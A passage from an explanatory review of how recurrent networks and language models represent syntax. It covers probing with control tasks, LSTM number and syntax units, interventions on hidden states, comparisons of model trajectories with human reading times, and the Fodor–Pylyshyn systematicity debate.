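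They then trained linear probes to predict each method's values from the hidden state after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the network should currently add or subtract, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

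Testing two methods on the same states partly guards against an overly powerful probe, since a probe that could learn anything would have fitted both. However, a linear probe can miss values that the network stores non-linearly, so its poor fit is evidence against the recursive method but does not rule it out.

The cumulative method doesn't fit perfectly either. The probes' predictions changed gradually where the correct values change abruptly. The predictions were also good for left-branching expressions, such as (((8 - 3) - 2) - 4), but poor for right-branching ones, such as (8 - (3 - (2 - 4))). Hupkes and colleagues expected the reverse, because only left-branching expressions require the cumulative method to return to an earlier sign. They don't explain the mismatch, but the network may partly ignore brackets. In the left-branching example, every number takes the sign directly before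 it, so brackets make no difference. The right-branching example equals 8 - 3 + 2 - 4, so the network has to track how often the sign has flipped.

### Does the probe read the property or learn it?

A probe can score well by memorising its training labels. If the hidden state reveals that the current word is "walk", for example, the probe can learn that "walk" is a verb, even if the network has no category of verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) breaks the construction of a control task into two steps, to which one adds a comparison:

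1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label, such as "noun" or "verb", which stays the same wherever the word occurs.
2. Relabel the corpus accordingly.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels and compute selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them itself. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

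The random labels may not be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a doubtful result from the measure. A prompt-based probe reached about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. A high control score can also come from the network, because a state that identifies the current word contains everything needed to look up that word's random label.

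Agreement over a distance needs a slightly different control, because after "boy who boys" the current word gives no clue to the main subject's number. One could give each noun a random label and train a probe to recover the main subject's label three words later. If the label could be recovered as well as the number, the network would be storing the noun itself and not specifically whether it was singular or plural.

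Such comparisons also need a measure of chance variation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs one control with random labels and another with random directions, and compares each result with the spread of its control scores. A gap of five percentage points is weak evidence if scores from repeated random labellings differ by ten.

### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested which parts of its state a network needs for agreement. They used an English language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text and released in 2018. It is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, and the first layer's hidden state is the input to the second. In the test, the model had to give "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after a beginning such as "the boy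 near the cars".

The researchers removed each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at 0, and repeated the test each time. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance (50%) in the harder sentences. Removing unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular.

| Sentence | Intact network | Unit removed | Accuracy after removal |
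|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 776 | 39.9% |

Each row covers 600 sentences with the same structure. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit changed accuracy by less than ten points.

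At "boy", the singular unit's input gate opens and its cell takes on a negative value. The input gate then closes, though not completely until a word later, and the forget gate stays near 1, so the cell keeps its value while the network reads "near the cars". Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's output weights raise the probability of singular verbs and lower that of plural ones. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. Elman had found a gap with similar timing on one principal component of his SRN, but here single units carry the information, and removing them shows that the network depends on it.

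Agreement in simple sentences survives these removals because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe at the subject on all the units except 776 and 988, then tested it at later words of sentences whose two nouns differed in number. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when every answer is reversed. At "cars" the score fell to about 0 because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. If they had lost the information, the score would have been 0.5. Ten units in the second layer behaved this way, and removing them harmed agreement in simple sentences.

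The number units also need a signal for when to store a value and when to release it. To find its source, the researchers looked for units that track syntactic structure. They measured depth at each word as the number of phrases opened but not yet completed, so "teachers" in "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers" has a depth of 6. Depth usually increases with position in a sentence, so they chose 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences such that depth and position were uncorrelated. A linear probe then accounted for 85% of the variation in depth on new data, a result that a steady drift through the sentence could not explain.

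Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this probe. Its cell activity rises from the subject to the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, even if another clause with its own verb comes between them. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so each unit keeps its value when new nouns appear. When the activity of unit 1150 drops after the verb, the number units can store the number of a new subject.

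Unit 1150 stays active through an embedded clause instead of stepping up and down, so it does not encode depth by itself. The evidence for its role is less direct than for the number units. The researchers removed it only together with the other syntax units. This reduced accuracy in sentences with an intervening noun more than removing the same number of random units did, though only marginally for one sentence type (p = 0.052). Its specific role is inferred from its activity and its connections, which agree very well.

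### Two long dependencies at once

If only one or two units carry grammatical number over a distance, they should be unable to store the number of each of two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They used Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network and 19 others that they trained in the same way from different starting weights.

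They first checked whether other networks had the same mechanism. Units with the expected gate activity appeared in 19 of the 20 networks. Some networks had units for only one grammatical number, and seven had a unit that stored both, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. For a plural subject followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and removing up to ten reduced it to about 10%. This shows that the networks predict a singular verb when they have lost the subject's number.

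The researchers then compared four types of sentence, in which the second subject and its verb were either adjacent or separated by another noun. The table gives results for sentences whose two subjects differed in number.

| Type | Example in translation | Network's accuracy on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Nearly perfect |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Nearly perfect |
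| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Above chance, with many errors |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Below chance |

In the successive sentences, the main number unit returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of the new subject. In the nested sentences, it still held the number of "son" when the embedded subject appeared. If the embedded verb came right after its subject, the units that track the latest noun could still supply the subject's number. When another noun came between them, the network tended to give the embedded verb the number of the main subject. It did better on the main verb, although that verb is further from its subject.

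This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used it to predict a specific, surprising failure before they ran the test. Silencing the number unit just before the embedded verb would test the explanation more directly. If the main subject's number causes the errors, silencing the unit should raise accuracy from below chance towards 50%.

Elman's network handled about three levels of nesting, but the Italian networks fail with only two subjects whose verbs have yet to appear, because too few of their units can retain grammatical number for long. The training data may not explain the failure, since the corpus contained about 80 million words, more than a child hears in the first three years. Sentences of the hardest type are rare in the corpus, but they are also rare in human speech.

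To see whether people have the same difficulty, the researchers tested 61 Italian psychology students. Each student read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed an error. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number. Like the network, people missed more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb when the two subjects differed in number. On the embedded verb of the hardest sentences, however, they remained marginally above chance (p = 0.028). Separating the embedded subject from its verb did not significantly change the effect of mismatched subjects in people, but it clearly made the network perform worse.

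The students and the network were not tested in quite the same way. The students judged verbs they had already seen and received feedback after every sentence, whereas the network had to predict the verb and never practised the task. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't process nesting recursively, because a recursive procedure would treat the inner clause the same way as the outer one. They leave open whether people process nesting in a different way from the network or only have more capacity, handling two long dependencies at a time where the network handles one.

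### Correcting the state in mid-sentence

Removing a unit shows that the network depends on it, but only by making the network perform worse. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, instead tried to repair the English network's agreement errors. They trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the hidden state, the cell state and the gates of each layer. The probes were most accurate on the second layer's cell state, averaging 91% in sentences where the network got the verb right and 65% where it got the verb wrong.

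To test whether the network encodes the subject's number the same way throughout a sentence, they trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. The sentences had the subject at step 0, a noun of the opposite number at step 3 and the verb at step 6. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, but those trained in between worked well at one another's positions. The network therefore seems to convert the subject's number into a more stable form soon after reading it. An analyst who chose an axis at the subject could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the network had lost the number two words later.

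In sentences the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any other noun had appeared. After the noun at step 3, their accuracy fell below chance, which means the network's state tended to indicate the wrong number well before the verb.

Giulianelli and her co-authors used this to choose where to intervene. They stopped the network after the subject, applied the probes to its hidden and cell states, and moved these states a little in the direction that would reduce each probe's error. For a logistic probe with the usual error function, this gives

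h_new = h + η (y - p) w

where y is 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one, p is the probe's estimate, w is its weight vector and η, which they set to 0.5, is the step size. If the probe is already confident and right, y - p is close to 0 and the state hardly changes. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Test sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
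| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The nonsense versions replace words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so that the model can't rely on meaning. The effect lasted, and later states also indicated the correct grammatical number more clearly. However, the test set has only 41 original sentences, so the improvement from 78.1% to 85.4% is a net gain of three sentences. The net gain of 18 among the 369 nonsense versions is stronger evidence.

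Changing the state early in the sentence, along the direction the probe found, alters the choice of verb several words later. This shows that the network uses information along that direction, though a comparison with random changes of the same size would make the evidence stronger. The method doesn't show how a network could correct itself, because the experimenters had to supply the right answer, y, for each sentence.

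### Swapping part of the state between two runs

Another way to intervene is to copy part of the state from one run of the network into another. If the copied part stores a particular variable, one can predict exactly how the output should change. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to count. Each network reads between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and must produce one response symbol per item followed by an end marker. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 were left out of training to test whether the networks could generalise to them.

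A network could solve this task with one count that goes up during the items and down during the responses. It could also count items and responses separately and stop when the two are equal. To test for a single count, the researchers look for a rotation Q of the state space after which some coordinates store the count, others store whether the network is reading or responding, and the rest store everything else. They then build a new state from two runs:

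h_new = Q⁻¹ [(1 - D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

The matrix D has a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate that stores the count and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the target run has read five items and the source run has read three. The new state takes its count from the source and everything else from the target. If the signal comes next, the network should produce three responses.

An optimisation procedure chooses Q to make such swaps succeed. Limiting Q to rotations, like keeping a probe simple, matters because a transformation that is too flexible might find a variable that the network doesn't really have.

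Grant and colleagues report that their recurrent networks developed a single count that rises and then falls. The count took values on a continuum, so it only approximated a variable in a computer program. The match was very close in some cases and failed in others, depending on the network's type and size and on the task, where seemingly trivial changes could make a large difference. Where rotations failed, the researchers tried a broader class of linear transformations.

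Some counting networks would fail this test. In the small networks trained on a^n b^n, different states represent the same number of unmatched a's in the two halves of a string, so copying a count from one half to the other would give the wrong result.

### Items stored by magnitude

Linear probes, rotations and principal components are all used to look for information in particular directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes GRUs that store information differently. The GRUs read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order.

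To illustrate the code, suppose a network stores two symbols, each A or B, in a single number. An A in the first position adds 1, an A in the second position adds 0.1, and a B adds nothing.

| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

A linear probe can read the first symbol by checking whether the number is above 0.5, but it can't read the second. From left to right, the second symbol is B, A, B, A, so no single threshold gets more than three of the four right. But once the first symbol is known, subtracting its contribution leaves 0 or 0.1, and a threshold at 0.05 separates the two cases.

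The GRUs do much the same with 30 symbols and nine positions. Each symbol has its own direction, the same in every position, and its position determines how far it moves the state along that direction. Earlier symbols move it further, because the gates that admit new input gradually close as the network reads. The output layer picks out the symbol with the largest contribution. When the network receives this symbol back as its next input, it removes that contribution, leaving the next symbol's as the largest. Csordás and his co-authors call this an onion representation.

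A plot of principal components would misrepresent such a code. If each magnitude were a tenth of the one before, the second symbol would add only a hundredth as much variance as the first, along the same directions, so the plot would show clusters for the first symbol and almost nothing about the others.

The researchers tested three hypotheses on networks of different sizes by trying to change particular symbols in memory. The first two assume that each position, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, has its own set of directions, and they use swaps of the same kind as in the counting study. The third assumes a code by magnitude. To replace one symbol with another at position j, it adds the difference between their vectors, scaled for that position:

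h_new = h + s_j (e_new - e_old)

The scale s_j can differ between units. The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
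| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the magnitude hypothesis worked in the two smallest networks. Using separate directions would have required distinguishing 270 combinations of symbol and position in 48 or 64 dimensions, while the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. Probe results for the 64-unit networks also supported the magnitude hypothesis. Linear probes and probes with hidden layers could not recover the sequence in one step, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered it almost perfectly.

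Two checks make a flaw in the method unlikely. When the researchers prevented the scale from varying properly with position, accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%. Swapping directions worked in networks of the same size that were not fed their own outputs, so the method can find separate directions in a small network when they exist.

The last two columns of the table show that a successful intervention doesn't prove that the network uses the code the intervention assumes. In the largest networks, the magnitude intervention succeeds about 95% of the time, although these networks store each position in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaling can imitate the effect of gates closing one after another. The case for the third hypothesis in the small networks therefore depends as much on the failure of the other two as on its own success.

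The magnitude code suits a task in which the network retrieves items in a fixed order, and the researchers do not know whether networks trained on natural text use it. But the verbs in nested agreement also come in a fixed order, and a stack stored in a single numerical value also encodes its items by magnitude. A linear probe could read the top item of that stack but not the items below it. In a language model with such a stack, the probe would find the grammatical number of the innermost subject but miss that of the other subjects, even if the network used all of them.

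## Comparison of model paths with human reading

Researchers can change a network's hidden state and observe the effect, but they can't do the same with a reader's mind, so they usually measure reading time. In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records how long they spend on it. If a quantity computed from a network's path predicts where readers slow down, even after accounting for simpler causes such as long or rare words, then the path contains information related to comprehension. People may still process the sentence differently from the network, because the same sentence can be difficult for two very different systems.

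### Reading time as the time to reach an attractor

Tabor, Juliano and Tanenhaus (1997), in *Parsing in a Dynamical System*, tested this idea on the word "that". The word can be a determiner, as in "that cheap hotel was clean", or it can introduce a clause, as in "the lawyer insisted that cheap hotels were clean". In the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, "that" at the start of a sentence is a determiner 35% of the time and introduces a clause 11% of the time. After a verb, it introduces a clause 93% of the time and is a determiner 6% of the time.

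In the test sentences, the noun shows which use of "that" is correct, since the singular "hotel" in "that cheap hotel" needs a determiner and the plural "hotels" in "that cheap hotels" cannot take "that" as one. Readers should therefore have trouble with plural nouns at the start of a sentence and with singular nouns after a verb. The table gives the mean time, in milliseconds, that 36 students spent on the word after the noun.

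| Position of "that" | Singular noun | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sentence | 438 | 563 |
| After a verb | 492 | 433 |

Both differences are in the expected direction. But the preference is stronger after a verb, so frequency alone would predict the larger slowdown there. Instead, the slowdown was twice as large at the start of the sentence.

To explain the times, Tabor and colleagues trained a recurrent network much like Elman's on sentences from a small grammar and saved 6,000 of its hidden states. They treated each saved state as a fixed mass. When the network reads a new word, its hidden state becomes the starting point of a movable body, which the masses then attract:

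Δx = m Σ_i (x_i - x) / r_i^p

Here x is the body's position, x_i is a saved state, r_i is the distance between them, m sets the size of each step, and p determines how quickly the pull weakens with distance. Dense clusters of saved states act as attractors. The predicted reading time is the number of steps the body takes to reach one.

In an invented example, 60 masses sit at 0 on a line and 40 sit at 1, and p is 3, so each pull falls with the square of the distance. The pull on a body at 0.1 is 6,000 towards 0 and about 49 towards 1. At 0.4, the two pulls are 375 and 111. Both bodies end up at 0, but the second starts more than 20 times more slowly. A word can therefore take a long time just because its state lies between two clusters, without any misreading.

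The simulation reproduced the pattern in the table. A plural noun after an initial "that" landed near a weak attractor, because few sentences in the grammar begin with a clause. A singular noun after a verb and "that" was drawn to a strong attractor but started far from it. The model slowed down about one word earlier than the students, which may reflect the delay common in self-paced reading.

A second experiment gives a better reason to look at hidden states. "Visited" cannot take a clause, so "that" in "visited that cheap hotel" has to be a determiner. Readers were slower at "that" than at "those" in "visited those cheap hotels", even though "those" is less than a third as frequent in this position. A model that bases reading time on how often a word occurs in its context would predict the opposite. In the network, the state after "visited that" was shifted towards the states in which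 "that" introduces a clause, and the body took longer to settle. The network's outputs hardly distinguished the two words, so its predictions alone would probably have missed the effect. Architectural bias may account for part of the shift, though, because "that" enters the network through the same weights after every verb.

In the closest numerical test, Tabor and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units to predict what kind of phrase follows a verb. The training data were verbs from 4,798 corpus sentences, each paired with the word after it. Forty students read sentences in which a clause followed the verb with or without "that". Across 30 verbs, the model's settling time at "the" accounted for 45% of the variation in how much longer readers took when "that" was missing.

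This fit is less impressive than it looks because it depends partly on the network's error. After any of the 30 verbs followed by "the", the network rated a direct object as most likely, even for verbs like "insisted" that nearly always take a clause. All 30 states were drawn to the same attractor, so the settling times mostly reflected distance from that attractor, which was greater for verbs that more often take a clause. A simple count of how often each verb takes a clause might have fit the human data about as well. The researchers expected a more accurate network to have a second attractor for clauses. Verbs such as "said" and "thought" would then be close to it and quick to read, but the researchers did not test this prediction.

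They also tuned p by hand, mainly to make the attractors match the categories of the grammar, and they acknowledged that points arranged by hand could give the same predictions for the small grammars. The attractors are not fixed points of the recurrent network, whose own dynamics they had not found useful for this purpose. The results therefore support the idea that competition between similar contexts slows readers down, but they provide little evidence about whether readers update their state as an SRN does. In *Dynamical Models of Sentence Processing*, Tabor and Tanenhaus (1999) named the model Visitation Set Gravitation and extended it to effects of meaning.

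### The verb that English readers don't miss

Nested clauses allow a different comparison, between the errors of networks and those of people. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, contrast two sentences with roughly the same content:

- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

The first sentence is easy to understand. English speakers read sentences like the second with the intonation of a list of random words, and have trouble remembering or paraphrasing them. Studies have found similar difficulty in languages as different as French, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean, and people almost never use such sentences in speech. One explanation is that people's grammar allows unlimited nesting, but their memory is too limited to use it. Christiansen and Chater argue instead that people learn to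 process nested clauses from experience with particular constructions. They point out that practice and education improve performance, and that the same construction is harder in some languages than in others.

In 1999 they had already compared people with SRNs on several kinds of nested pattern. Counting, as in aabb, was the easiest for both. Engelmann and Vasishth, in *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German*, report that in the same work, after three nouns and two verbs, the network's outputs favoured an ungrammatical continuation that left out the third verb. English speakers make the same mistake. They rate sentences like "The judge that the reporters that the senators understand attacked the lawyers" as no worse than the full version, which has "praise" after "understand", and sometimes as better. German readers, however, find the full version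 easier.

Engelmann and Vasishth proposed that the difference between the languages comes from experience, since German relative clauses always end in a verb and so give readers more practice in waiting for one. A general limit on memory would not explain the difference. They trained ten SRNs with 60 hidden units on artificial English and ten on artificial German. At the main verb, the English networks made smaller errors when the middle verb was missing. The German networks made similar errors with and without the middle verb at that point, but slightly smaller errors for the full sentence at the next word, which roughly matches the behavior of German readers.

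Further simulations weaken this explanation. German requires commas around relative clauses, and when the researchers removed the commas from the training text, the German networks behaved like the English ones. Verb-final clauses were therefore not enough to produce the German pattern in an SRN. But adding commas to English did not remove the illusion in networks or people. The researchers suggested testing Hindi, which has verb-final relative clauses but does not require commas.

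These comparisons use the networks' prediction errors, so they test the hidden-state path only indirectly. Engelmann and Vasishth think the first noun leaves too weak a trace in the state to affect the prediction after the second verb. Measuring whether the paths for sentences with two and three opening nouns have merged by then would check this. Even if networks and people make the same error, they may make it for different reasons, as with nested agreement in the Italian LSTMs.

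### Leaving the recent direction

Most recent work predicts reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Two words with the same surprisal can move the hidden state in very different directions. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) asked whether this difference affects readers.

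His measure, trajectory extrapolation error, fits a straight line to the states after the last few words and extends it by one step. With three words, the standard least-squares fit predicts the next state as

(4h_(t-1) + h_(t-2) - 2h_(t-3)) / 3

and the error is the distance from there to the actual state. If the last three states were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the prediction is (3, 0). A word that moves the state to (3, 0) has an error of 0, while one that moves it to (2, 1) has an error of 1.41, although both steps have a length of 1.

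Barenholtz computed this from the hidden states of GPT-2, a transformer, using mainly layer 6 of the 12 in its smallest version. He used two sets of self-paced reading times. One came from more than 2,000 people who read garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong analysis, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The other was the Natural Stories corpus, which has reading times from 181 people for ten stories totalling about 10,000 words.

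On the garden-path sentences, extrapolation error improved predictions that already used word length, position, frequency and the previous reading time, but surprisal did not (p = 0.71). The table shows the improvement in AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, from adding extrapolation error to a model that included surprisal.

| Layer | Words used for the line | Improvement in AIC |
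|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 56.4 |

Barenholtz writes that a three-word window at layer 6 consistently did better than longer ones, and he suggests that this may match how far ahead people plan their speech. The table does not support a special role for three words, since a seven-word window did better at the same layer and a five-word window made no difference. The analysis also used only 24 items, and the effect weakened when each item had its own baseline. In two larger versions of GPT-2, the three-word measure gave improvements of 13.1 and only 1.6.

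In the stories, surprisal and extrapolation error were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.044). Words with high surprisal alone took about 4% longer to read than words low on both, and words with high extrapolation error alone took about 0.8% longer. For a word that normally takes 300 milliseconds, the delays are about 12 and 2.4 milliseconds. Many of the words with high extrapolation error alone were connectives like "and" and "that", which are easy to predict but begin a new phrase.

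In a regression that also included the length of the step from the previous state, an increase of one standard deviation in extrapolation error was associated with only about a 0.1% increase in reading time (p = 0.012). Longer steps went with faster reading, and Barenholtz takes this as evidence that the direction of the change, rather than its size, slows readers down. But in Pythia, another family of transformers, the coefficients for the two measures had the same sign. Adding extrapolation error improved AIC by 67.0 and 13.3 in the two Pythia models, compared with 2.5 in GPT-2. The statistical effect is therefore fairly general, but Barenholtz's interpretation of it is less secure.

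### Does the path have a direction to leave?

Barenholtz also measured how well the model's path keeps its direction. At layer 6, the absolute cosine between the fitted line and the step to the current word averaged 0.44. For the next step, it fell to 0.10, compared with 0.029 for random directions. He concludes that the path is continuous over a few words but has no lasting momentum, because the model computes each state afresh from the full context.

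Even the continuity is doubtful, because ignoring the cosine's sign treats a reversal as a continuation. If successive states were unrelated points scattered around a common centre, the fitted line would point from h_(t-3) to h_(t-1), and the next step, which starts at h_(t-1), would on average lead back towards the centre. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine for that step would be close to -0.5, or 0.5 without its sign, and the cosine one word later would be close to 0. With a five-word window, the unsigned cosine for the first step would be about 0.45, and Barenholtz measured 0.39. His figures are therefore close to what a path with no continuity would give. Extrapolation error may still predict reading times, but perhaps because it identifies words with unusual states. Reporting the cosines with their signs would help to distinguish this explanation from one based on continuity.

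At the final layer, the value stayed at 0.54 for the next three steps. The path could have kept a steady direction, but steps back and forth along one axis would give the same value.

Sentence boundaries may also confound comparisons between model paths and reading times. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) compares human reading times in stories with several measures from a large language model. The model's path briefly straightened at the last word of a sentence, while surprisal and step size peaked just after it. Readers may also change pace at a full stop for unrelated reasons, and a control for word position cannot remove an effect confined to one or two words. A study of path direction should therefore check whether its result holds within sentences.

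Other researchers have compared how straight a path is in different layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed in 2023 that language models learn to straighten the paths of sentences, which helps them predict what comes next. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) replicates the effect in Google's transformer Gemma-2-27B with 600 passages of text. Straightening increased through the early layers, peaked between layers 15 and 25, and declined towards the output. The effect was weaker for random text, so it depends on the structure of language as well as the model's design.

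This finding is consistent with the rapid loss of direction in GPT-2. When successive states are unrelated, each step turns by about 120 degrees from the last. A layer that reduced the average turn to 100 degrees would straighten the path considerably, but extending the last step would still predict the next one poorly. Straightening between layers is also not, by itself, evidence about human readers, since it involves no reading times.

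### Why a transformer's path is a different kind of object

An SRN's next state depends only on its previous state and the current word, so if two sentences bring it to exactly the same state, their paths will coincide for as long as the same words follow. A transformer instead keeps the states it has computed for earlier words and uses an operation called attention to draw on them. In a model such as GPT-2, the state at layer l after word t is

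h_t^(l) = G_l(h_1^(l-1), ..., h_t^(l-1))

All the inputs come from the layer below. The previous point on the path, h_(t-1)^(l), is not an input, although it can affect later words through higher layers. Two sentences can have the same state at layer 6 after one word and different states there after the next, even if the next word is the same, because their stored states below layer 6 differ.

One can still validly describe the layer-6 states by drawing a line through them, and compare the line's bends with reading times. But no map takes one point on the line to the next, so one cannot look for fixed points or use eigenvalues to calculate how long a difference between two sentences will last. One could treat all the stored states as a single state of a dynamical system, but that state would grow with every word, and a path through one layer would show only a small part of it.

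Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue that transformers implicitly represent sentences as functions of continuous time, even though they receive separate words. They found this in models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and take it as a sign that such models process language very differently from people. This continuity would make a curve drawn between the words more natural, but the state at one point on the curve would still not determine the state at the next.

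## The dispute over whether a path contains constituents

Linguists call the units that make up a sentence its constituents. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the words "who Mary chases" are a constituent inside a larger one, "boys who Mary chases". A tree diagram shows such units directly, but a path through state space is only a series of points. Before Elman published his paths, philosophers were already arguing about whether a network could represent constituents, and his 1991 paper was partly a reply to them.

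### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) starts from the fact that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. A person who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could lack it, because one can learn any entry without the rest. Such a person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

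Real speakers are different because they build sentences from reusable parts. Suppose they know that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Once they know the verb "loves", they can form four sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought, arguing that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must be made of the same parts. They expect this of animals too, and bet that no ordinary animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

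A network with one unit each for John, loving and the girl fails this test, because the same three units are active whoever loves whom. A network could instead use separate units for John as the lover and John as the loved one. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that these two units would be no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle", so a network could easily have one without the other. They accept that a network could implement a system of symbols with the right structure, but then the symbols would explain systematicity and the network would only implement them. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates this as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they wanted to replace.

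### Words as cues

Elman proposed that words are cues that guide the network from one grammatical state to another. On the conventional view, a listener instead retrieves a fixed representation of each word and fits it into a structure. Elman compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, its effect depends on the numbers before it, and the right sequence opens the lock. The numbers are "present" in the open state only because they brought it about. He adds that the network, unlike a lock with its one correct combination, has many grammatical states.

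Elman thought a network could generalise despite this sensitivity to context, and that it does so by learning to respond to more abstract contexts, such as "after a plural subject" instead of "after boys".

The comparison shows how a sequence can determine a state without being stored in it, but it doesn't answer the challenge. A lock that opens on 3-7-5 may do nothing on 5-7-3, which makes it more like the phrase book than like a speaker. To answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, the step from subject to object would have to be about the same whichever noun is involved:

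h(girl, object) - h(girl, subject) ≈ h(boy, object) - h(boy, subject)

If this held for all nouns, "boy" as subject and "boy" as object would be systematically related, unlike two arbitrary units. Elman's 1990 clusters contain hints of such a pattern, but his 1991 plots can't be used to test for it because they don't vary the noun.

### Parts that one can recover

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, and in a longer paper of 1990, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked a kind of representation. In a concatenative scheme, the whole physically contains its parts, as the formula "P&Q" contains a "P". A scheme is functionally compositional if general and reliable processes can build the whole from its parts and break it down into them again. The whole need not contain the parts in between.

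His example uses Gödel numbers, which code each logical formula as a single number. If "not" has the code 3 and "P" has the code 5, then "not P" has the code

2³ × 3⁵ = 1944

The number 1944 equals 2³ × 3⁵, so dividing it repeatedly by 2 and 3 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, even though neither digit appears in "1944". The stack stored in a single number, described earlier, works the same way.

Van Gelder argued that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He thought networks had the resources to explain systematicity, since they would give similar sentences similar vectors and later processing could respond to the similarity. But he admitted that connectionists had barely begun to build that processing.

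### Do recoverable parts cause anything?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a reply first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) count one expression as a classical constituent of another only if it physically occurs whenever the larger expression does. Being able to recover it from the larger expression is not enough. According to Aydede's reconstruction in *Language of Thought*, their main concern is causal, because thinking has to respond to the structure of a thought and a part that isn't there cannot influence anything, even if it could be extracted later.

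Aydede replies that they never argue for this last step, apart from asking how else a process could respond to structure. The whole vector is physically present, and if its numbers vary systematically with the parts, a process can respond to that variation. He doesn't conclude that connectionists have won, because he thinks a network that responded to structure in this way would still have a language of thought. In his view, whether a representation physically contains its parts is a question of implementation.

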